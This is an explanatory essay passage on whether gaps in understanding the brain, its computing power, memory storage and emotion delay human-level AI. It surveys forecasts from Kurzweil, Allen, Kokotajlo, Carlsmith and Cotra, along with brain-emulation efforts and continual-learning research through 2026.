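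Kurzweil reasoned that the genome holds the brain's design and that this design would take roughly a million lines of code. The genome contains about 800 million bytes, which compress to 50 million, and about half of those concern the brain. The biologist P. Z. Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010) that the genome contains no such design. A brain grows through billions of cells interacting with one another and their surroundings. Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein only 184 amino acids long. Biologists couldn't work out what it does from its sequence, so they had to alter proteins and measure the effects on others.

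Kurzweil replied that he had cited the genome and the brain's repetitive structure as evidence that the brain is simpler than it looks, and that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. By his account, the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times. He also said he had allowed two decades, not one, for learning the brain's basic principles, which would put that at about 2030.

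Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, thought the corrected date made no difference. He argued that Kurzweil could not derive a year from exponential progress because he had not estimated how much scientists already knew, how much they needed to know or how quickly they were learning. The complexity brake argument has the same weakness. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* notes that without comparable measures of progress, nobody can tell whether progress is too slow, and the remaining distance too great, to meet a particular date.

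Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had ignored the book he wrote to answer such criticisms. He attributed the objections to "scientist's pessimism", saying that people struggling with the next generation of a technology find it hard to take a description of the tenth generation seriously. That may explain why some experts are too cautious, but it doesn't show that these objections are wrong.

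His genome figure is a better rough measure of what a brain starts with than of what an adult brain contains. Similarly, engineers can write the code to define and train a simple language model in a few hundred lines, but training a large one sets hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody wrote. A genome works only inside a cell, however, so growing a brain from one in software would require simulating the chemistry cells use to read it.

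### Copying a brain and matching its performance

As AI Impacts reconstructs Allen's case, the software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or engineering something equivalent from scratch. Without understanding the brain, builders can't take the first route and probably can't take the second. Allen and Greaves had to rule out the third with a separate claim, that AI research was far from success and was not accelerating. That claim was reasonable in 2011, but progress in AI can overturn it without any discovery about the brain.

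People who want to copy a brain have a much greater need to understand it, since they must decide which features to reproduce. In Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* (2010), Horgan wrote that neuroscientists don't know what a simulation should include and what it can leave out. The neurobiologist Steven Rose, whom he quotes in the later article, suspects that genes and hormones process information too. If so, a model made only of spikes would omit something important.

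Rose also imagines a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain while he watches a red bus go by. He argues that it couldn't reveal what he feels, because his response depends on his whole history, including a childhood incident in which a bus nearly ran him over. This is a serious obstacle to uploading Rose into a computer. But a driverless car only has to notice the bus and avoid it, and engineers have built cars that do so without knowing how Rose does it.

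Even copying a brain may not, in principle, require understanding it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. A photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read, but only because the marks on the page are all that matters. Nobody yet knows which features of a brain a copy would have to capture.

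Builders do not always need an explanation before they can make a system that performs well. In 2010 Myers named protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its sequence, as an unsolved first step towards simulating a brain from genetic data. Ten years later DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It had learned from known structures, and it does not explain how a chain of amino acids folds. Myers also predicted, correctly, that no computer would be able to derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence by 2020.

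Language models are a broader counterexample. They write working programs and solve hard mathematical problems, even though their builders can't fully explain how the models produce their answers, let alone how people do. Builders might still need an explanation of the faculties that machines lack, but anyone who argues this needs to give a reason why those faculties differ from the ones machines acquired without anybody explaining them.

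Knowledge of the brain has still helped builders. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition network on what physiologists had learned about the visual cortex of cats, and it became a forerunner of the networks that later transformed computer vision. Without a full explanation of the brain, engineers have fewer such hints, which is a reason to expect somewhat slower progress.

### Birds and airplanes

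Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that the brain's mysteries are almost no evidence that powerful AI is far off. Even if people could build powerful AI simply by making a plain neural network ten times the size of a brain and training it for ten times as long, he argues, brains would look just as they do now. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give an animal more time to die before adulthood. Evolution would therefore have packed clever shortcuts into a small brain even if a big, simple one could do the same things. We should expect brains to be complicated and puzzling whether powerful AI is near or far, so their complexity should hardly change a forecast.

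Kokotajlo supports this with the history of flight. In the late 19th century, people watched buzzards cross the sky without moving their wings and could not explain it. A skeptic could have listed many such mysteries, but people built airplanes anyway. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect data on the power and weight of old engines. The engines had improved steadily, and powered flight arrived about when their power-to-weight ratio matched that of bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

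The inventors of the airplane still had to understand some things about flight. According to *Brains planes blimps and algorithms*, a forum post whose author thinks AI does resemble the brain, the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, helped develop simple models of lift, and tested those models in wind tunnels. In 1901 their gliders produced much less lift than published data had led them to expect, so they took their own measurements on about 200 small model wings. They also learned to balance a glider by twisting its wings, an idea Wilbur Wright connected with watching birds.

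Their rival Samuel Langley lacked this knowledge. His engine produced about 52 horsepower and weighed around 200 pounds, giving it nearly four times as much power per pound as the Wrights' engine. His aircraft still crashed into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew, so a strong engine was clearly not enough. But Kokotajlo's claim about the decade holds, because the Wrights had the missing knowledge at almost the same time.

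The Wrights learned how wings and propellers work, mostly by testing artificial ones. They did not need to explain feathers or flight muscles. AI researchers similarly train many networks to find out which ones learn well. The analogy suggests that builders must understand a good deal about the task, and that they can gain that understanding from their own machines.

Allen and Greaves had also compared brains with birds. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their remark that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also need to know how the parts work together. They were right about simulating a bird, but engineers did not need to simulate one to build airliners.

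Flight is only one case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and asks for a wider study. Other cases are mixed. Chemical companies have turned nitrogen from the air into fertilizer on an industrial scale since 1913, while biochemists still debate exactly how bacterial enzymes convert nitrogen at ordinary temperatures. Scientists have understood for decades how hemoglobin carries oxygen, but hospitals still have no artificial blood in general use.

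Kokotajlo also says that, to succeed, an argument from the brain would have to show both that some property is necessary for powerful AI and that researchers won't find it soon after they can train large enough networks. He tries this with data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A machine that learned to run a company as slowly as current systems learn might make ruinous mistakes, or the business might change before it finished learning. Larger networks need fewer examples, but if they still needed far more than people do, researchers would need new ideas, which could take decades.

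He considered this a good argument but did not accept it, partly because he had not checked its claims. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about birds, citing their energy efficiency, which airplanes turned out not to need, or their control in the air, which the Wrights soon achieved by other means. Models' need for so much data has not kept them from doing long programming tasks, but it may matter more in work where examples are scarce.

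### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Kokotajlo's comparison with engines requires an estimate of the brain's computing power, as bird muscle provided a figure for flight. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, found that robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each signal. Matching the retina would therefore take 10^6 × 10 × 100, or 10^9, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10^14. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

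In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The method he trusted most estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms. If a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

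Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain, running on 20 watts, can erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP requires erasing at least one bit, the brain can perform no more than that many FLOP per second.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and he put the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10%. Both figures assume that someone has the right software. In 2020 a processor costing about $10,000 could perform around 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly Moravec's figure for a whole brain, but no program could make it think like a person.

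### Biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra accounted for creating the software in her four-step Biological Anchors model of 2020. Developers create such software by training a network, so she estimated how much computing the training would take. Her target was transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

1. Estimate the computing needed to run the finished system. Cotra started from about 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain and used a central guess of 10^16, since engineers' designs might be less efficient than evolution's.
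2. Estimate the computing needed to train it, using six biological "anchors". The smallest is a human lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. The largest is evolution, for which she estimated 10^41 FLOP in the nervous systems of all our ancestors. One of the other four takes the size of the system from the human genome. The remaining three extrapolate from existing neural networks, and differ in how long a system must act before it learns whether it did well.
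3. Give each anchor a weight. The three based on neural networks got 65% between them, the genome and evolution 10% each, and a lifetime 5%. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of them would be enough.
4. Work out when the training becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, and that the largest training budget would grow for some time before leveling off.

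The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by about 2031 and a 50% chance by about 2052.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power matters less than one might expect. If the training requirement is *k* times too low, the price of computing halves every *h* years, better algorithms halve the requirement every *a* years, and budgets double every *s* years, the date moves later by

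log₂(k) / (1/h + 1/a + 1/s) years.

A thousandfold error is about ten doublings. The table shows how long they take at different rates of progress.

| What improves | Delay from a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| Price only, halving every 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Price only, falling tenfold every four years | 12 years |
| Price and algorithms, each halving costs every 2.5 years | 12 years |
| The same, with budgets doubling every two years | 8 years |
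| Training computing growing 4.5 times a year, with algorithms halving the requirement every eight months | Under 3 years |

The tenfold fall every four years is the rate Grace (2015) used, and the last row uses growth rates Epoch AI estimated in 2024. Neither budgets nor chip production can grow that fast for long. If growth slows before developers reach the new requirement, the delay will be longer.

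The choice of anchor matters far more. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP is 10^17 times the figure for a lifetime. That gap is about 56 doublings, which would take around 70 years at the rate in the third row. The main disagreement is therefore about how much of evolution's computation builders must repeat, and measuring the brain's speed more accurately would not settle it.

Training runs have already passed the lifetime figure. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by 2025 the largest runs exceeded 10^26, the amount for a lifetime if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP per second. In Kokotajlo's essay, the character who expects AI soon allows no more than a few years after training runs reach the lifetime figure to work out the details. Four years after PaLM, machines can do much more but still lack some human abilities, and the few years that character allowed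 are nearly over.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected this approach to forecasting entirely in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He pointed out that nobody would have predicted AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with as much energy as a brain uses. Machines use energy differently from brains, and he saw no reason to expect them to need a similar amount of computing either. The amount depends on how good the builders' methods are, and a new method could reduce it enormously.

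This is a strong objection to treating any anchor as the amount of computing that AGI will require. It is weaker against Cotra's use of anchors, because she spread her probability over an enormous range and allowed for better algorithms. It also doesn't support forecasts of a long wait, since a method that needs less computing than a brain would make AGI arrive sooner.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. She had come to think that a less capable AI, one that could automate AI research, would be enough, and that developers might not need the most expensive kinds of training. She had also seen deep learning keep improving with scale, sometimes surprisingly fast. None of these reasons involved a discovery about the brain. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s.

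### Attempts to copy a brain

The argument that builders must first understand the brain is strongest for brain emulation. In 2009 Henry Markram said of simulating a human brain, "we can do it in 10 years". By 2015 his team had simulated about 31,000 neurons of a young rat's cortex, or one for every 2.8 million neurons in a human brain. The European Union backed the much larger Human Brain Project, which he helped found and lead. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014 about its aims and management, and he lost his leading role the following year. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced brain atlases and research tools, but no simulated human brain.

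Researchers have made more progress on maps of how neurons connect.

| Animal | Extent of the map | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Nearly all the connections of its 302 neurons | 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly | A whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections | 2024 |
| Mouse | One cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 520 million connections | 2025 |

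Forty years after the worm's map appeared, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded how others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. A scan of the wiring misses these signals, which is a problem for Cannon's suggestion that scanning can replace understanding.

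The fly has given better results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used its wiring map to simulate the whole brain with very simple neurons, and correctly predicted which cells take part in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a similar model to a simulated fly body. The body moved in response to the model's signals, but separate software worked out the leg movements. So researchers can learn a lot about some behaviors from a wiring map before they understand every cell, though a simulated fly that does everything a real one does is still some way off.

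Lack of knowledge about the brain is a bigger obstacle to simulating it than lack of computing power. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. But they had to estimate much of the wiring from statistics, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, and the simulation does not reproduce a mouse's behavior.

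Allen and Greaves have so far been right about how hard it is to copy a brain, and forecasters who rely on emulation, as Hanson does for his nearer date, should account for that. Over the same years, however, developers have built machines that can do a working week of programming, and they did so without copying a brain.

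## What is not understood about memory, and whether it delays machines

Memory is a useful test of the four-premise argument because neuroscientists and engineers each have an unsolved problem with it. Neuroscientists don't know exactly how a brain stores what it has learned, and engineers have not built an AI system that keeps learning while it is being used, as a new employee does on the job. Solving one problem wouldn't necessarily solve the other, and they have different implications for when human-level machines will arrive.

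### What is known about memory in the brain

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory. Working memory keeps a few things in mind for immediate use, such as a phone number someone is about to dial. Short-term storage holds about seven items for 15 to 30 seconds, according to the review *Evolution of memory system‐related genes*. Long-term memory includes episodic memory for events (a birthday dinner), semantic memory for facts (the capital of France), and memory for skills (riding a bicycle).

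Doctors learned from a patient, Henry Molaison, that these kinds of memory depend on partly different brain systems. In 1953 a surgeon treating his epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. Molaison kept many older memories and could hold a number in mind by repeating it, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. He could still learn skills. Over three days he became much better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he never remembered practicing.

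Long-term memories seem to rest on stable physical changes in the brain, which researchers call engrams. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reviews the evidence. Surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their memories afterwards. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a new memory if an animal receives them around the time of training, but don't affect recall if it receives them six or more days later. The main candidates are changes to synapses, the connections between neurons. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly helps another to fire, and experimenters have since observed lasting changes of this kind.

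New memories of events also take time to stabilize. According to Rugg and Renoult (2025), engrams, or memory traces, in the hippocampus encode patterns of activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Remembering a birthday dinner reinstates some of the cortical activity that its sights and voices caused. During sleep the hippocampus replays recent patterns, and the cortex gradually takes up what they have in common. Neuroscientists call this consolidation, and its details are still unsettled. Day-long recordings in rats, reported in The Transmitter, suggest that REM sleep preserves new memories while deeper sleep adapts and updates them. Some stored memories can also become fragile again when an animal recalls them.

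In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT altered mice so that neurons active during a chosen period would make a light-sensitive protein. The researchers gave the mice electric shocks in one box during that period, which tagged some of the hippocampal cells that were active as the fear memory formed. When they later shone light on those cells in another, harmless box, the mice froze in fear. The following year they created a false memory by tagging cells that were active in a safe box, then reactivating them while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice became afraid of the safe box.

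These experiments show that researchers can trigger a memory by activating particular cells, but not which part of those cells or their connections holds the content. Similarly, someone can open a file by clicking on its name without knowing how the disk stores it.

### Synapses or molecules

The standard view is that synapses store long-term memories. The vast majority of studies support a role for them, but Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, judged that conclusive proof was still missing. One difficulty is that a memory can last for decades, while the cell keeps replacing the proteins at a synapse as they wear out. PsyPost describes a possible explanation, in which a protein called KIBRA marks the synapses involved and helps an enzyme that strengthens them stay attached as other parts are replaced.

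The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks most researchers are wrong to look for memories in the strengths of synapses. He and Jesse Langille set out an alternative in *Locating the engram*. He starts from the fact that animals remember quantities. A desert ant runs straight back to its nest after wandering in search of food, so it must have kept track of distance and direction. He argues that a brain has to store such numbers and retrieve them for later calculations. The strength of a synapse seems badly suited to this, because many different histories can produce the same strength. He would look instead for molecules inside neurons that encode a number, much as DNA encodes a protein.

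Some of his best evidence comes from a 2014 experiment at Lund University in Sweden. Researchers repeatedly paired two stimuli, separated by a fixed delay, and recorded from single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets. The cells learned to pause their firing at about the right time. Because the researchers were stimulating the cells' inputs directly, it was hard to attribute the timing to the rest of the network. This is good evidence that a single cell can learn an interval, but much weaker evidence that brains store memories of events the same way. Artificial networks also show that many connections together can store quantities that no single connection could.

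Even if researchers found the engram, they would still have to read it. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, the group Aspirational Neuroscience offers $100,000 to anyone who can read one nontrivial memory from a map of a brain's synapses. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* shows that this is possible in theory in some simple model networks. In one classic model, two cells get a connection of +1 if they are in the same state and −1 if they are in opposite states. If the connection between cells 1 and 3 is +1 and both have a connection of −1 with cell 2, the stored pattern must be "on, off, on" or its reverse. But researchers couldn't tell from the connections what the pattern represents. In a real brain, they would also have to separate millions of overlapping memories without being sure of the rule that stored them.

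### What neuroscientists believe

A prominent 2016 review claimed there was a clear consensus that synapses are the site of memory. To check this, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed two groups between August and October 2024. Among people who had published on the physical basis of memory, 33 replied, or 12.1% of those the invitation reached. Among researchers listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference, 279 replied, or 7.3%. Of these 312 people, 230 finished the survey.

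Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than in molecular details. Only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, even one that included its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. So at least 24.9% of respondents agreed that memory is stored mainly in connections but did not agree that a snapshot would be enough to read it. Many thought that reading a memory would also require recordings of brain activity (46.5%) or information about the animal's experiences and mental states (43%).

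Memory researchers did not agree on which features matter. They have no agreed equivalent of the genetic code, in which three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein.

The survey's next question was about a brain preserved under ideal conditions with chemicals and cold. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that it would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents were close to the median. The median was 30% among the memory specialists and 50% among the conference group. This difference was not statistically significant, but there were so few specialists that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Respondents also tended to expect other people's estimates to resemble their own, apparently unaware of the split.

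The researchers also asked when someone would first emulate a whole brain.

| Animal | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date is less precise than it looks, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. The low response rates also call for caution. But the invitation did not mention preserved brains or emulation, so enthusiasm for those ideas probably didn't determine who took part.

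The date of 2125 applies only to emulation. Machines built in other ways store what they learn quite differently.

### How a language model remembers

A language model has two kinds of memory of its own, and developers often add a third. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, hold its general knowledge and skills. Its context window is the text it can take into account at once, including the current conversation. The third is an external store, a set of files or a database that software searches for relevant passages to copy into the context window.

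In most systems the weights stay fixed after training. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, the condition Molaison had. A model can use what it learned in training and what is in its current input, but it retains nothing from that input afterwards. The comparison slightly understates the model's limitation, since Molaison could still improve a skill through practice from one day to the next.

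A larger context window postpones the problem. People speak about 150 words a minute, so eight hours of continuous talk comes to 72,000 words, or roughly 96,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A window of a million tokens would hold about ten such days. In the standard design, doubling the length of the text also roughly quadruples the computation needed to compare each token with the others.

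New training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which complicates the obvious solution of continuing to train it on what happens to it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers, then lost much of that ability as it learned to add two.

An even smaller model shows why this happens. Suppose it gives the number of legs an animal has, using one weight for "animal" and another for "bird". Its answer for a dog is the "animal" weight, and its answer for a robin is the sum of both weights. After each mistake, training changes the weights involved by equal amounts, just enough to correct the answer.

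| Training step | Animal weight | Bird weight | Legs on a dog | Legs on a robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the dog | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Learn the robin | 3 | −1 | **3** | 2 |
| Review the dog | 4 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Review the robin | 3.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Training the model on robins made its answer about dogs worse, because both answers use the animal weight. The model could have stored both facts, since weights of 4 and −2 give the right answer for each. But the training data on robins contained no information that the animal weight was already correct.

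The same example shows how the usual remedies work. Replay, which mixes old examples with new ones, halves the remaining error about dogs in each round. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. If the penalty were high enough to fix the animal weight at 4, learning about the robin would move the bird weight straight to −2. A third option, used in *DYNA* (2026), is to store new information in an external network of facts. Nothing can then overwrite the weights, but the model itself doesn't improve either.

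These remedies become harder to apply as a model grows. Developers can't replay all of a large model's training data every time it learns something new, and they don't know which of its billions of weights support which skills.

### Learning on the job

Hendrycks and colleagues give the gap a number in their ten-part score, where each ability is worth up to ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
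|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Storage was the only ability on which both models scored zero. The storage test covers things people do without noticing, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday, summarizing the end of a story they read the day before, or applying a new balance sheet format that a colleague explained earlier in the week. Retrieval concerns knowledge from training. GPT-5 earned four points on it and lost others because it often made things up.

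A total of 57% doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weighting lets a system score well even if it can't retain anything between sessions. With perfect scores on everything else, such a system would total 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that it would be functionally impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also reports geometric means, which one score near zero can pull close to zero. For example, GPT-5's average for working memory falls from 43.8% to 1.9% because the model scored zero on the auditory part.

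Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and external search as workarounds that hide the missing ability. For forecasting what machines will do, though, a workaround that works is good enough. Saved notes can handle a grocery list or a preferred format. The hard cases are things people learn but can't easily write down.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to use language models for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had also started with weaknesses, but noticed what worked and improved. A model could pick up his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

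Patel compares writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone without letting anyone practice. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play perfectly the first time. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Patel therefore thought that existing models would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment if AI progress stopped in 2025. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

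Karpathy bases his estimate of a decade partly on the same complaint. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said, according to Fortune (2025). On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Karpathy why it would take a decade rather than one year or 50. Patel said he himself had no idea how to estimate a date for continual learning.

Later progress has weakened part of this case, since agents now complete some week-long software tasks without human-like learning on the job. But METR's tests leave out most of what an employee learns in six months about the code, the customers and the boss. *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (Tech.eu, December 2026) reported that businesses still have to guide their models repeatedly, as though they were new employees. The article is about a company that has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells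 a remedy, but the article's description matches Patel's.

### The reply that the gap is tractable

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, think the gap will close soon. They sort the advances that AGI still needs into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the design behind all current language models. They expect ordinary engineering to fix nearly every weakness in the table. The exception is memory storage, which they call the most uncertain, though they think a standard breakthrough would probably be enough.

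Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition with Hendrycks, gives even odds that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with no points for storage can't score more than 90%, so his forecast requires a model that earns at least half of the storage points. He argues mostly that large companies are working on the problem and have ideas similar to methods they already use. That is a good reason to expect progress, but companies have also spent years on other problems that looked nearly solved, such as dependable self-driving cars.

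Two replies to Patel's essay explain why the wait could be short. In one, a commenter who had worked on *AI 2027* gives even odds that machines will learn on the job by the end of 2028, because he expects automated research to have sped up progress by then. Before that, he imagines a crude version in which developers retrain a model on its recent work, first every week and then every day.

In his reply, Ryan Greenblatt is more cautious about dates but questions whether people learn in a fundamentally different way from machines. He thinks people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thinks machines are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from few examples, but are improving at both. He also expects machines to automate AI research before they match the best human learners. He estimates that a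 human lifetime involves about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation, so a training run of 10^27 FLOP uses more computation than 3,000 lifetimes. If machines learned as much as people do from the same amount of computation, a run that size would make them vastly superhuman almost immediately.

Patel later argued that the companies' behavior counts against short timelines. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a forum copy of his essay, notes that developers pay for training environments to teach models to browse the web or use Excel, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such things themselves. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company that expects a breakthrough in two years still wants a product that can use Excel now. In the same essay, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that a company would probably release a first version of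 continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

### Results from 2026

The most developed attempt of the year, Google's *Language Models Need Sleep*, borrows openly from neuroscience. While "awake", the model takes in new information and holds it in parts that change quickly. It then stops taking input and "sleeps" in two stages. In the first, the training software unlocks unused weights in a slower-changing part, and the smaller version of the model teaches the enlarged one what it has learned. New knowledge is stored in fresh weights instead of replacing old ones, as when the small model above learned about robins by changing only the bird weight. In the second stage, which the researchers call dreaming, the model generates its own practice material and trains on the best of it.

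Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* summarizes the results Google published in October. As the model learned several unfamiliar languages in turn, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell, while models given ordinary further training forgot them. Google's method also beat ordinary training at absorbing facts from documents and did well on a test of recall from texts of up to ten million tokens. Its mathematics result used a model with 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading systems. These tests show real progress against overwriting, but none of them resembles six months in a job, where the model would also have to work out which experiences were worth learning from.

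In a November preprint, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and elsewhere gave a model access to its own weights and asked it to improve them without any training tools. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's score on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Most sessions ended without a submitted edit, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Continual learning requires gains to accumulate, but each session started again from the original weights.

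Researchers still disagree about how serious catastrophic forgetting is. Several papers argue that reinforcement learning causes less of it than training on worked examples, but *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes this in its title. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a stake in the answer, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience. He is less enthusiastic about current systems, and says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

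### Which claim supports a later date

Our ignorance of how the brain stores memories gives little reason to expect a long wait for machines that perform like people. Engineers have borrowed replay and the general idea of fast and slow memory, though no one has settled whether the content of a memory is stored in synapses or molecules. If engineers needed that answer, the survey would be discouraging, because even specialists disagree about which features matter. But overwriting is a problem in artificial systems, where engineers can read and change every weight and test a solution in an afternoon.

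Gallistel's theory would not help the pessimists much either. If he is right, brains need a memory that can store a number and retrieve it exactly, which computers have had since the 1940s. His theory could matter indirectly, because estimates of the brain's computing power that count synapses may be too low if much of the computation happens inside cells. But even a large error in those estimates changes the forecast date less than one might expect.

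The missing ability is a better reason for a later date, because many jobs depend on it and it scored zero in both 2023 and 2025. An invented forecaster shows how much difference it could make. Leaving learning on the job aside, she gives a 50% chance that machines will match people by 2030 and 80% by 2040. She thinks there is an 80% chance that they need this ability, and that researchers will achieve it by 2030 with a probability of 60% and by 2040 with a probability of 95%. If these judgments are independent, her overall chances are

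2030: 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.60) = 34%

2040: 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 77%.

The gap lowers her forecast for 2030 by 16 points but her forecast for 2040 by only 3. To expect it to cause a delay of many decades, she would have to believe that researchers will probably still be stuck on it in 2040, and the results from 2026 make that harder to believe. Someone whose original 50% already accounted for machines' poor memory has no reason to lower it again.

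The people who study this gap most closely give dates that fit this pattern. Khoja gives even odds by 2028 and Patel by 2032, while Karpathy estimates about 2035. They disagree largely about whether AI can take over AI research before it learns as people do. If research depends on judgment that people acquire over years of trying things, AI's inability to learn that way would also slow its work on fixing the problem, and Karpathy's later date would look more reasonable.

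## What is not understood about emotion, and whether it delays machines

When IEEE Spectrum asked for dates in 2017, Ruchir Puri of IBM instead said that a champion chess or *Jeopardy!* program is fundamentally different from a human brain, which involves caring, empathy and sharing, and that machines might lack these traits "for a long time". Many people share this view. An article in The Conversation listed a lack of emotional awareness among the things holding AI back, although all five experts it quoted still expected AGI.

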